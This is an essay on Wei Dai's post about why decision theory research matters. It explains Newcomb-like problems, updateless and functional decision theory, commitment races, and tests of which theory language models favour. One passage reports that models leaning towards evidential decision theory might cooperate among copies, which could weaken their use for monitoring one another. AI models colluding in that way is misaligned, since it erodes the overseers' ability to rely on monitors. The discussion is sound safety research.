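# Wei Dai's "On the Purposes of Decision Theory Research"

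## The post and the decision theory behind it

"On the Purposes of Decision Theory Research" is a short post that Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, published in 2019 on the discussion site LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Dai lists four purposes of decision theory research and rejects two others. Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given the chooser's beliefs and goals. Dai had proposed his own decision theory ten years before the post.

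Wei Dai wrote for readers who already knew the rival theories. Two thought experiments, Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, are enough to introduce them. Both are contrived and involve a predictor of almost magical skill, but they reveal differences between theories that agree about nearly every everyday choice.

### Newcomb's problem

A player faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the closed box, which philosophers call "one-boxing", or take both, which they call "two-boxing". Yesterday, a predictor that is right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

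Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by its expected value given that the player chooses it, or in other words, by how good the news of that choice would be. If the player one-boxes, there is a 99% chance that the million is there, for an expected value of $990,000. If the player two-boxes, there is a 1% chance of the million plus a sure $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and it would do so even if the predictor were only slightly better than chance, as long as its accuracy was above 50.05%.

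Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the value of what they would cause. The player's choice can't change what is in the closed box, so the probability *p* that it holds the million is the same either way. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so a player who follows CDT takes both boxes.

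A player who expects to two-box, and therefore sets *p* at 1%, values two-boxing at $11,000 under either theory. The two calculations differ only in the value of one-boxing, which this player does not expect to choose. It is worth $990,000 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT.

Two-boxers argue that a friend who could see inside the closed box would advise taking both, whatever was in it. One-boxers answer that they end up rich. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that a player who gets the worse set of options can still choose well from it. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one and 47% gave some other answer. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and staff of the grantmaker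 Open Philanthropy, MIRI's Rob Bensinger calls CDT the dominant theory among working decision theorists. MIRI was the main centre of theoretical research on idealised agents when Dai wrote.

EDT has an awkward case of its own, the smoking lesion. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence of having the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend against it, although quitting would not prevent cancer. Many philosophers take this as a reason to prefer CDT. Abram Demski, one of the MIRI researchers in the exchange, denies that the theories differ here. The usual argument for that view is that smokers who have already noticed their craving learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so EDT gives them no reason to abstain.

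### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, the predictor explains all this, and the player has to decide whether to hand over $100.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), assuming the predictor makes no mistakes. A policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the player knows that the coin landed tails, though, paying just loses $100. CDT therefore recommends refusing, since paying causes no benefit. EDT also recommends refusing, because given tails, paying is evidence only of a $100 loss. A player who follows EDT does well in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay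 here, and anyone known to reason this way gets nothing on heads.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009, the player pays. An agent that follows UDT works out which policy, meaning a complete plan of what to do upon each possible observation, looks best from before it has observed anything. It then does whatever that policy prescribes. As the LessWrong user AlephNeil explains in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the ordinary method is to start with prior probabilities, update them on the evidence, and choose the act with the highest expected value. UDT skips the update and chooses the policy with the highest expected value under the prior probabilities.

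For most purposes this makes no difference. AlephNeil notes that a player with a good memory, facing only chance, can follow the ordinary method and reach the same result. The two methods give different results when the player forgets things, or when someone else's behaviour depends on the player's strategy and not only on the player's past actions.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a less exotic example. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is a good judge of character will give her a lift only if she is going to pay once she reaches town. AlephNeil scores being left in the desert at 0, being rescued without paying at 10, and being rescued and paying at 9. A traveller who decides by what is best once she is in town would keep the money, so the driver predicts this and leaves her in the desert, where she gets 0. A traveller who follows UDT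 pays and gets 9.

Besides refusing to update, Dai's UDT treats a choice as the output of an algorithm that may run in more than one place. The predictor in counterfactual mugging might find out what the player would do on tails by running a copy of the player's reasoning. One computation then produces both the payment on tails and the forecast that earns $10,000 on heads, and the agent should choose that computation's output with both in mind. AlephNeil argues that the puzzle is then equivalent to a game in which the predictor's move really belongs to the player. The puzzle is much easier in that form, but a reader first has to accept that a person and a functionally identical automaton do not differ in principle.

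The recommendation is still odd. The agent pays $100 knowing it will get nothing back, and the argument for paying rests entirely on how things looked before the toss. It is unclear how long before the toss the agent should judge from, which Demski calls a basic problem with UDT. Demski asks which prior the agent should use, how much of what it knows it should set aside, and whether realistic agents have a single prior at all or only a series of half-coherent states of belief. Demski has at times thought updatelessness doomed as a principle, while still wanting a theory in which the agent pays.

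### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), published by MIRI, is related to UDT. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares introduced the name in 2017. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm is computed. FDT replaced Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, under which the player refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

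There is some confusion about how FDT differs from UDT, even among people who work on them. Bensinger says that MIRI intended FDT as a name for the whole family of UDT-like approaches, partly because "UDT" had come to mean several things and seemed unlikely to catch on. Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher in the conversation, sorts decision theories by three separate questions: whether the agent identifies with its algorithm or with one physical body, whether it evaluates options as CDT does or as EDT does, and whether it updates on what it has observed. Garrabrant sees FDT as mostly an answer to the first.

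Dai is not a co-author of the FDT paper. Soares recalls that he declined partly because of a disagreement about how an agent should work out what would follow if its algorithm returned a different output. A deterministic algorithm has only one output for a given input, so any other output is logically impossible. The paper reasons about these impossible cases with a causal diagram, as CDT does. Dai preferred a method closer to EDT, in which the agent is uncertain about the logical facts themselves and conditions on each possible output. So two years before his post on the purposes of the research, Dai, who invented UDT, already disagreed with the leading published version of the idea on a technical point that nobody had resolved.

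### How Dai came to the subject

Dai's reputation outside AI safety comes from cryptography. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Wei Dai*, he earned a computer science degree at the University of Washington, worked in Microsoft's Cryptography Research Group and developed Crypto++, an encryption library. He is best known for b-money, which he describes on his home page, *Wei Dai*, as a scheme for untraceable digital pseudonyms to pay one another and enforce contracts without outside help. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* traces his writing from the Cypherpunks mailing list in 1994, through several other lists, to LessWrong from 2009. In 2026, the introduction to Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy* gave his work on AI safety, decision theory and metaphilosophy as much prominence as his cryptography.

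Dai came to decision theory through probability. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recalls thinking, at about 20, that Bayesian probability offered an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief that a reasoner revises as evidence comes in. But some puzzles remained, including cases of copying, forgetting, and indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. Suppose someone duplicates a woman overnight and the two wake in identical rooms. Each may know every fact about the experiment and still not know whether she is the original. It is hard to say what probability she should assign to being the original, or what evidence could bear on the question.

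At about 25 Dai turned to decision theory for help. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had tied probability to rational choice, so the foundations of choice seemed a promising place to look. Dai also thought that getting decision theory right might matter a great deal for AI. UDT reflects this history. The woman in the identical room does not need to work out which woman she is before she acts. She can ask which policy would be best, given that both women will carry it out. Bensinger reports hearing UDT described as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence and position. On that description, the theory is about which decisions to make and does not use an agent's expectations about which copy it will turn out to be.

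In Dai's view, he and others made some progress, but a full solution proved pretty hard. He later moved on to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical problems get solved.

### What Dai lists, and what he disclaims

Dai wrote the 2019 post after Bensinger had explained, in a 2018 comment, why MIRI worked on decision theory. He speaks in it only for himself. He gives four uses for the research:

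1. It can teach people something about the nature of rationality and of philosophy, and help with the problems of normativity (what it is for someone to have a reason to do something), metaethics (what moral claims are about, and whether any are true) and metaphilosophy. One of Dai's examples is whether "realism about rationality" is correct, which is roughly the view that there are objective truths about rational thought for a theory to capture. Another is whether philosophers can make real progress in decision theory and, if they can, what kind of thinking they do it with.
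2. It can help people understand how AI systems might fail because of flawed decision procedures. Dai includes procedures implemented *by* an AI as well as those implemented in one, so a system that designs its own successor falls under this heading too.
3. It can bring progress on intellectual puzzles that seem directly related to decision theory. Dai mentions free will, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not worked out. He adds three of Bensinger's examples: counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination.
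4. It can put human rationality on firmer foundations.

The research is not, for Dai, a way to do either of the following:

5. Supply a correct decision theory that developers could use as the specification for a superintelligent AI, or as a target for its training to approximate.
6. Supply arguments that a particular AI, planned or already in existence, is free of decision-theoretic flaws. A flaw in this sense is a fault in how an agent chooses, such as one that lets others exploit it or stops it from cooperating.

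Dai's disclaimers are more surprising than the uses he lists, because readers would naturally expect someone who proposed UDT and worries about AI to want the theory built into one. Dai doubts that human researchers will solve decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future, and he thinks Bensinger either did not share this doubt or chose not to emphasise it. He also thought that uses 1, 2 and 4 were new compared with Bensinger's comment.

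One early reader objected that items 1, 3 and 4 could apply to many kinds of research, and asked whether Dai had considered other ways of reaching the same ends before settling on decision theory. Dai answered that he had not, but had since done so and added to his research interests as a result. He also said that the question mistook the purpose of the post, which was to explain why he was still interested in decision theory even though he was not optimistic about a definitive solution. He had not compared decision theory with other research and was not arguing that people should do more of it.

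Issa Rice and David Manheim read Dai the same way in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022). They quote the second use as an example of arguing that such research is valuable without claiming that it should take priority. They add that this kind of argument is easier to defend but less interesting, because it doesn't help anyone decide where to put limited money and people. That seems fair, and Dai more or less concedes it in his reply to the reader.

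When the reader pressed him, Dai tentatively compared decision theory with other philosophical problems that bear on AI safety, such as how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience. Decision theory felt more tractable to him. He thought that a proposed theory has to handle many problems at once, so clear progress is easier to recognize and there is less of the back-and-forth between camps that is common elsewhere in philosophy. But he acknowledged that there had been little clear sign of progress in recent years, and he thought people with different intuitions should work on whatever looked most promising to them.

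## Solving puzzles and foreseeing how AIs will choose badly

Progress on intellectual puzzles has the longest track record of the uses on Dai's list. UDT at first looked like a large step forward because it seemed to handle anthropic reasoning, counterfactual mugging, Newcomb's problem and cooperation between psychological twins all at once. In September 2023, fourteen years after proposing it, Dai published a list of seven problems he had hoped to see solved before he turned to metaphilosophy. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of them, and most were wide open. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, but he thought it had shown that decision theory is more puzzling than people had realized.

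### Problems that UDT left open

One problem concerns indexical values, which are preferences about what happens to oneself in particular. Suppose a selfish woman learns that someone will duplicate her overnight, and that in the morning one of the two will get a chance to take $100 at a cost of $1,000 to the other. Tonight she wants both of them to leave the money alone, since she could be either one. But in the morning, the one who gets the chance cares only about herself and takes the money. She would therefore rewrite her values tonight if she could, which is why Dai says that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. UDT avoids the conflict by assuming a utility function that scores whole histories of the world without specifying which person in them is "me".

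UDT also turns anthropic reasoning into a question about preferences. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the duplication happens: on heads the woman wakes alone, and on tails two of her wake in identical rooms. Anyone who wakes can pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total winnings of everyone who wakes, buying loses $6 on heads and gains $8 on tails, so she should buy. If she cares about their average winnings, buying loses $6 on heads and gains only $4 on tails, so she should refuse. A "thirder", who on waking gives heads a probability of one-third, would also buy the ticket, while a "halfer", who gives it one-half, would refuse. According to UDT, the two may just want different things. Dai is not sure that this solves the problem. Someone still has to explain where such preferences come from and whether any are right, and he points out that people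 have a poor record of solving ethical problems.

The problem of logical counterfactuals is easiest to see in a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For Newcomb's problem, the arrows run from the player's algorithm to both the prediction and the choice, from the prediction to the closed box, and from the box and the choice to the payoff. EDT treats the choice as evidence about everything else in the diagram. CDT cuts the arrow into the choice and sets the choice directly, so the prediction doesn't change. FDT sets the algorithm's output, which affects both the choice and the prediction.

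This method works if someone has already drawn the arrows. But the link between two computations is logical, and there is no agreed rule for how far it extends. If the predictor runs a rough summary of the player's reasoning, or a different program that happens to give the same answers, it is unclear whether changing one output should change the other. Dai prefers conditioning on the uncertain output, which needs no arrows but has trouble with an agent that can prove what it will do, since that agent is no longer uncertain about its output. Dai considers it an open question how to define either method and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions.

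### A tournament that favours CDT

Dai thinks game theory also gets more confusing when the players are updateless. One of his examples uses the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so CDT recommends it. Two UDT agents do better because each recognizes that their choices will match, so both cooperate.

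Now suppose a large population is 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents, paired at random. Everyone knows the proportions, but nobody knows who is who. The UDT agents cooperate, getting 3 from one another and 0 from CDT agents, for an average of 2.7. They have no better policy, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected. The CDT agents defect, getting 5 from UDT agents and 1 from one another, for an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

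Converting to UDT would lower a CDT agent's payoff from 4.6 to about 2.7. Even if all the CDT agents converted together, everyone would get only 3, so they have no evident reason to convert. This bothers Dai because a major argument for UDT had been that agents able to rewrite themselves would want to become more like UDT agents. The puzzle is well known in the field, and Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* includes a tournament with 99 agents from the UDT family and one CDT agent.

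One reply is that the minority profits because others mistake it for the majority. Any player does well when others wrongly think their choices are linked to his, just as he does when he can cheat undetected, and no decision theory can prevent that. Dai answers that no one is tricked in the tournament. The UDT agents know that one opponent in ten will defect and doubt each opponent exactly as much as they should, yet they still do worse than the minority.

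Another reader attributed the result to group size. If two groups each try to maximize their own members' average payoff, the smaller one can defect without doing worse, but the larger one can't. Dai pointed out that the situation is not symmetrical, since a few UDT agents among many CDT agents gain nothing. He also doubted that UDT agents care about one another in the way this explanation requires, because a UDT agent would exploit another if doing so had no bad consequences for itself.

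Neither reply removes the puzzle, but it is narrower than it first looks. The UDT agents make no mistake, given who else is in the population. The tournament undermines only the stronger claim that everyone has a reason to become a UDT agent.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, gave a more technical reply. Her infra-Bayesian theory replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with sets of distributions, and an agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. In a part of the theory that was still unpublished, each agent starts by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members are asking for and settles on that.

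Kosoy applied this to a three-player version of the game. Three identical hagglers all end up cooperating, but if one lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, the other two may cooperate while it defects. A CDT agent could therefore become a haggler without losing anything, provided it lowered its demands slowly enough.

Kosoy also argued that no theory can do best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Any sane driver swerves for a rock, so a rock does better against a sane driver than another sane driver does. Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory, so its success does not raise the same question about which theory to adopt.

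Dai found the haggling account plausible if the mathematics worked out. That was uncertain, since Kosoy corrected some of her own claims during the exchange and acknowledged that three very different hagglers might all defect. Dai also wanted to know how an agent should choose its prior, which affects how fast it lowers its demands. Kosoy thinks priors are subjective and no single one is correct, which Dai had already said he would find unsatisfying. His worry seems justified, because the advantage CDT agents had in the original tournament now goes to whoever starts out stubborn. Kosoy herself notes that players who can all choose how stubborn to be are in something like a game of chicken.

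### Decision theory for people

Dai also hoped that the research would put human rationality on firmer foundations, but two of the problems on his 2023 list are obstacles to this. People can't read their own source code, whereas a UDT agent has its source code and inputs available as strings of symbols. For the agent, what its output implies about similar agents is therefore a well-defined mathematical question, even if it is a hard one.

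According to Arbital, voting is perhaps the most realistic case. A voter may suspect that people who think as she does will stay at home if she does. Voting is probably worth the trouble if her decision is correlated with those of ten thousand others, but if it is correlated with nobody's, she has only the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote. The difference matters under UDT, but the theory provides no way for her to find out which situation she is in.

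One reader objected that people reason like this all the time. They ask what would happen if nobody voted or everybody dropped litter, and they think of this as being a decent person. The objection is fair and suggests that UDT captures part of ordinary morality. But "what if everybody did that?" assumes that everybody's choices are correlated, and the difficult cases are those where only some people's are.

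The other obstacle is indexical values. Most people would presumably care more about their own pain than about an exact copy's, and UDT can't represent that preference. Kosoy regards the preference as a failure of rationality, like the impatience that leads people to make plans and then abandon them. She thinks a rational person's copies would negotiate a shared set of values. Perhaps they would, but Dai was asking what to do about the values people seem to have now. So far, the research has done more to cast doubt on ideas about human rationality than to support them.

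### Commitment races

The remaining use Dai gives for decision theory research, and the one that bears most directly on AI safety, is understanding how AI systems might fail because of flawed decision procedures. Suppose two agents, A and B, have $10 to divide. Each states the least it will accept, in whole dollars, and neither gets anything if the two demands add up to more than $10. A carefully works out what B will do before deciding. B foresees this and binds itself to accept no less than $9. Once A discovers this, it does best to take $1, because otherwise it gets nothing. If A had insisted on half without thinking about B, and B had foreseen that, A would have got $5.

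This is a commitment race, in which each agent gains by binding itself before the other does, and so is rewarded for making permanent decisions when it knows least. The race becomes more dangerous when both agents understand it. If A also binds itself to $9 before looking at what B has done, both get nothing, and with higher stakes the result could be a conflict that neither wanted.

B can effectively move first even if it commits long after A was built, as long as B can predict A's reasoning and A will treat B's commitment as settled. Researchers call this order "logical time", in which one agent's reasoning starts from another's conclusions.

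The natural remedy seems to be updatelessness, which would have A adopt whatever policy seemed best before it had thought about B, such as refusing anything under $5, and stick to it. This would require A to disregard logical facts it had worked out for itself, and Dai reports that it is unclear how to make the obvious version work. An agent that commits while it knows very little may also bind itself to a foolish demand.

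Another proposed remedy is for A to try for a fair split first and then reject greedy demands often enough to make them unprofitable. If A accepts B's demand for $9 only half the time, B can expect $4.50, less than the $5 from an even split. This costs A an average of 50 cents. The objection is that B may have a different idea of fairness, or may have bound itself to punish agents that hold out for A's idea of it. Whether the policy pays depends on which opponents A is likely to meet, which A has to guess in advance.

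The example also assumes that B can predict A well, bind itself irrevocably, and be sure that A will find out. People can rarely do all of this, but programs that can inspect each other's code might be able to.

### Copies of one model

Developers run many copies of the same AI model, so a model may often deal with near-duplicates of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, two copies that follow CDT will both defect, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. But the copies have the same weights, and if they also have the same instructions, reasoning that leads one to cooperate will probably lead the other to cooperate too. A copy that follows EDT or UDT takes this into account and cooperates, even if the two never communicate. Someone who assumed that all capable AIs follow CDT could be badly wrong about how a group of copies would behave.

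Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says it is worth testing which decision theory a model favours because models that lean towards EDT might cooperate better among themselves, which could make it harder to rely on them to monitor one another. Other agents might also find it easier to cooperate with such models.

CDT also has risks. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a 2026 LessWrong post, a team at Redwood Research worries that AIs following CDT would be exploitable and bad at mutually beneficial cooperation. The team also fears that developers could train models towards CDT without noticing. Such forecasts require knowing what each theory recommends and which one a system follows. Whether they also require new theory is disputed.

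### Stated views and behaviour in language models

In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and his colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Its capability questions have objectively correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a particular case. Its attitude questions ask what the model itself would choose where CDT and EDT disagree. The team found that models with a better grasp of the theories tended to agree more with EDT. Weaker models might have had the same leaning but been too confused to express it, so the team controlled for how well each model understood the scenario. General capability still predicted agreement with EDT.

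The dataset, now called DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions by Epoch AI's count. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 scores 98%. The best models can clearly identify what the theories recommend, but it is harder to tell which theory they favour.

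When Anthropic tested its recent models on the same dataset, it found the same link between understanding and agreement with EDT. Both increased when the models did more reasoning before they answered. The transcripts suggested that Mythos 5 might be following FDT rather than EDT, since the two usually agree on these questions. Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend in 102 transcripts. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it gave FDT's answer in 10 of those.

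In one of those 12 cases, a perfect predictor sends an agent a letter asking for $100 million. A scandal would cost $150 million. The predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. FDT recommends refusing, because a policy of paying does not make scandals less likely. Mythos 5 refused to pay.

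These results are suggestive, but no expert labelled the questions with FDT's answers, so the count depends on Mythos 5's own understanding of FDT. Anthropic adds that the model may have been responding partly to signs that it was being tested.

The FDT explanation fits an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, less well. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's system card, members of the DTBench team classified 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain those disagreements. The team also noted that the two theories agree on almost the whole dataset, which makes it poorly suited to telling them apart.

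Less formal tests have also found a preference for one-boxing. In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model its author tried favoured one box, and warned that the reasons an AI gives may not be its actual reasons. The seven models in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* also favoured one box in early 2026.

The 2026 test then reduced the prize in the closed box from $1,000,000 to $1,001, and two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. The post seems wrong to treat switching as a sign that a model was not reasoning from principle. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so EDT itself recommends two-boxing. One-boxing is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek but still took one box, which is harder to justify.

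All these results concern what models write about hypothetical cases, and there is much less evidence about how they behave. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a 2026 experiment that trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The experimenters sampled 16 responses to each prompt, graded each by the average score it would get against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

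This favours defection. If half of the 16 responses cooperate, each cooperator averages about −0.07 points and each defector about 1.07. The defectors are reinforced, even though all 16 responses would score 1 point each if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

The effect carried over to the model's stated views. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's, and only 2 moved the other way. This is a good example of the use Dai had in mind, because decision theory gave the experimenters a reason to expect the change before they looked for it. However, they designed the training to produce the effect as easily as possible, and they think developers are very unlikely to train models on such exact twin dilemmas. The pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in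 more realistic training with several agents.

There are no recent measurements of behaviour outside such experiments. None of these tests measured whether copies of a released model cooperate with each other in ordinary use. A model's answers about Newcomb's problem are weak evidence of what its copies would do.

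## Why Dai does not seek a finished theory to build into an AI

Dai does not expect decision theory research to enable people to work out the correct decision theory and build it into an AI before the AI becomes powerful, although that would be an obvious way to prevent such failures. He also does not expect the research to show that any particular AI is free of flaws. The same argument supports both claims.

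### Why a search for flaws never ends

Any decision theory people devise might have a flaw they have not noticed. To show that a theory had no flaws, researchers would need a formal definition of a flaw. Nobody has one, and any proposed definition could itself be mistaken. Dai concludes that researchers can only look for behaviour that people would recognize as a flaw, and that however long they look, they may have missed something.

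A mathematical proof can rule out only the flaws that it defines. Suppose a developer defines a flaw as a willingness to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, then proves that an AI would never accept such a set. Even if the proof is correct, the AI might still give up $9 of every $10 to any opponent that commits itself first, because the definition doesn't cover bargaining. Likewise, someone who tested theories only on Newcomb's problem would have no reason to suspect that an EDT agent would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

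Dai's pessimism comes from a broader view of philosophy, which he set out five months earlier in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). Mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes, but in philosophy it is possible that no fixed number of rounds is enough. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can change its output, and that solves a problem if its output eventually settles on the right answer. An observer can never tell whether the current answer is the last one. Elsewhere he cites Solomonoff induction, a formal ideal of prediction that favours simpler explanations. It once looked very good but turned out not quite right, and he doesn't see how researchers could become confident that their next idea was any different.

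If no theory can warrant that confidence, it seems unwise to have a superintelligent AI devote its abilities to carrying one out. Dai would rather it put them into philosophy, including the search for better decision theories, at least until it concludes from that work that it is time to do something else. He calls it potentially dangerous to put superhuman amounts of computation into anything but philosophy. But an AI has to make some decisions while it is still thinking, so it needs some procedure for making them.

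The argument also explains why Dai values decision theory as a way to learn about philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he says philosophy is so slow that it is better used to find faster methods than to answer questions one at a time. Philosophers who worked out how science should proceed did more good than they could have done by settling scientific questions themselves. Decision theory similarly provides a method for making individual choices, and metaphilosophy would provide one for doing philosophy. UDT is a useful case to study because it looked like real progress and then stalled. Someone who understood why both happened would know more about what an AI has to be able to do.

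### The meta-level objection

A commenter on the 2019 post doubted that Dai had avoided the need to solve decision theory. The commenter argued that if researchers could ensure that an AI would find and fix every flaw in its own decision theory, they would already have solved decision theory, if only indirectly. The commenter also asked how anyone could trust an AI to repair itself without first verifying that it had no flaws. The commenter granted that an exploitable AI might be acceptable if it fixed itself within 100 years and nobody exploited it before then, but saw no definitive evidence that building one without flaws was impossible, and so no reason to stop trying.

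Dai accepted that a solution at the meta level would also solve decision theory. He thought the meta level was the easier route, just as someone who needs to factor a large number does better to look for a factoring algorithm than to try to factor it directly. This is a good reason to work on the method first, but the analogy omits the difficulty of checking the answer. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying, whatever method produced the factors. There is no such check on a decision theory, so a faulty philosophical method could produce a faulty theory without anyone noticing.

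That makes the question of trust harder, because nobody can verify an AI's way of doing philosophy either. Dai guessed that correct metaphilosophy might have a bigger "basin of attraction" than correct decision theory. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. If the basin is large, an AI that starts with a somewhat mistaken idea of how to do philosophy will use it to notice and correct its mistakes, so its builders only need to start it close enough to the right idea.

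As evidence, Dai said that people clearly do not already use a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one, but plausibly do already have a metaphilosophy that would lead them to the correct metaphilosophy. The claim about decision theory has some support, because there is a good argument that an agent that relies on CDT to improve itself never arrives at UDT. The claim about metaphilosophy is much weaker. People have invented decision theories that depart from how they habitually choose, which suggests that philosophical reasoning can make some corrections. But it is unclear whether it leads to the truth, because nobody knows what the correct metaphilosophy is or whether human reasoning is heading towards it.

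Some of Dai's own recent comments also count against the guess. He says that most people seem to lack both the raw cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a positive way, and that philosophers who have read the same literature can disagree completely about what follows from it. If the basin were wide, we would expect them to agree more. And even if careful human philosophers are inside the basin, an AI that has learned to imitate their writing may not be.

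### Black boxes and white boxes

In his 2013 post *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai compared ways of giving an AI the philosophy it needs. In the most direct approach, which he calls normative AI, researchers solve all the philosophical problems themselves and code in the answers. Besides being very hard, this would require them to foresee every philosophical problem the AI could face until the end of the universe. The fifth item on his 2019 list, a correct decision theory to use as a specification, is part of this approach.

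A black-box metaphilosophical AI would consult the minds of human philosophers, for example by simulating them, so its builders would not need to understand how philosophy works. But people can't easily test something they don't understand. The AI might also need superhuman power before it could run the simulations, and it could do great damage before getting any philosophical guidance. One reader replied that people could develop and test brain simulations themselves, and the AI would then only have to care about the result of running them. Dai had also suggested waiting for brain simulations, but he was fairly convinced by the objection that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive first.

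To build a white-box metaphilosophical AI, researchers would have to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach, mainly because so few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence it was too hard. But he saw no clear hint of how to proceed, and he preferred to make people smarter before anyone tried to build such an AI.

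Training a model on philosophers' work is a possible middle way, but it might teach the model only part of philosophical reasoning. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides that reasoning into proposing ideas, judging them, and changing how one does both in response to what has come before. A model might learn to judge arguments fairly well, but it would have few examples of important new ideas to learn from, and the changes in a philosopher's outlook are mostly hidden. A published paper on counterfactual mugging, for example, contains the finished argument but little about how its author came to find the problem worth writing about.

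One reader proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning, improving them, and checking them against one another and against unseen human reasoning. If the models came to rate one another's conclusions as acceptable, people could act on them. Dai replied that the models might all fail on an entire class of problems that nobody had thought of and so nobody would have tested. He thought it less risky to give a group of excellent researchers a safe place to work and as much time as they wanted.

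### Son-of-CDT

The case for getting decision theory right from the start depends on what happens when an AI with the wrong theory improves itself. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Sunday and will later face Newcomb's problem. If the predictor will examine it on Monday and then fill the boxes, becoming a one-boxer will cause the million to be there. If the predictor already examined it on Saturday, becoming a one-boxer will only cost it $1,000. The agent therefore rewrites itself to take one box from Monday's predictor and both boxes from Saturday's. The resulting agent, which researchers call "Son-of-CDT", has no incentive to modify itself further, and it is not a UDT or FDT agent.

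In a 2018 exchange with the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, Yudkowsky argued that Son-of-CDT would remain exploitable. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. An opponent that follows a logical decision theory (Yudkowsky's term for the family that includes FDT) predictably refuses anything less than $9.99. The CDT agent treats this policy as a fact it can't change, so it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent.

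The CDT agent also sees no point in building a tougher successor. The opponent has already simulated the agent's reasoning and decided to refuse less than $9.99 from any successor the agent builds. The agent thinks its choice of successor can't affect a decision already made, so it builds one that also settles for a cent, as the opponent predicted. An FDT agent would see that its choice and the prediction come from the same computation. It would build a successor that held out for more, and an opponent that foresaw this would gain nothing by being greedy.

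Cohen was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would bring about a good future. He asked why such an agent could not work all this out and replace itself with an unexploitable agent before any dangerous opponent existed. Yudkowsky answered that the agent would expect a future opponent to ignore the attempt.

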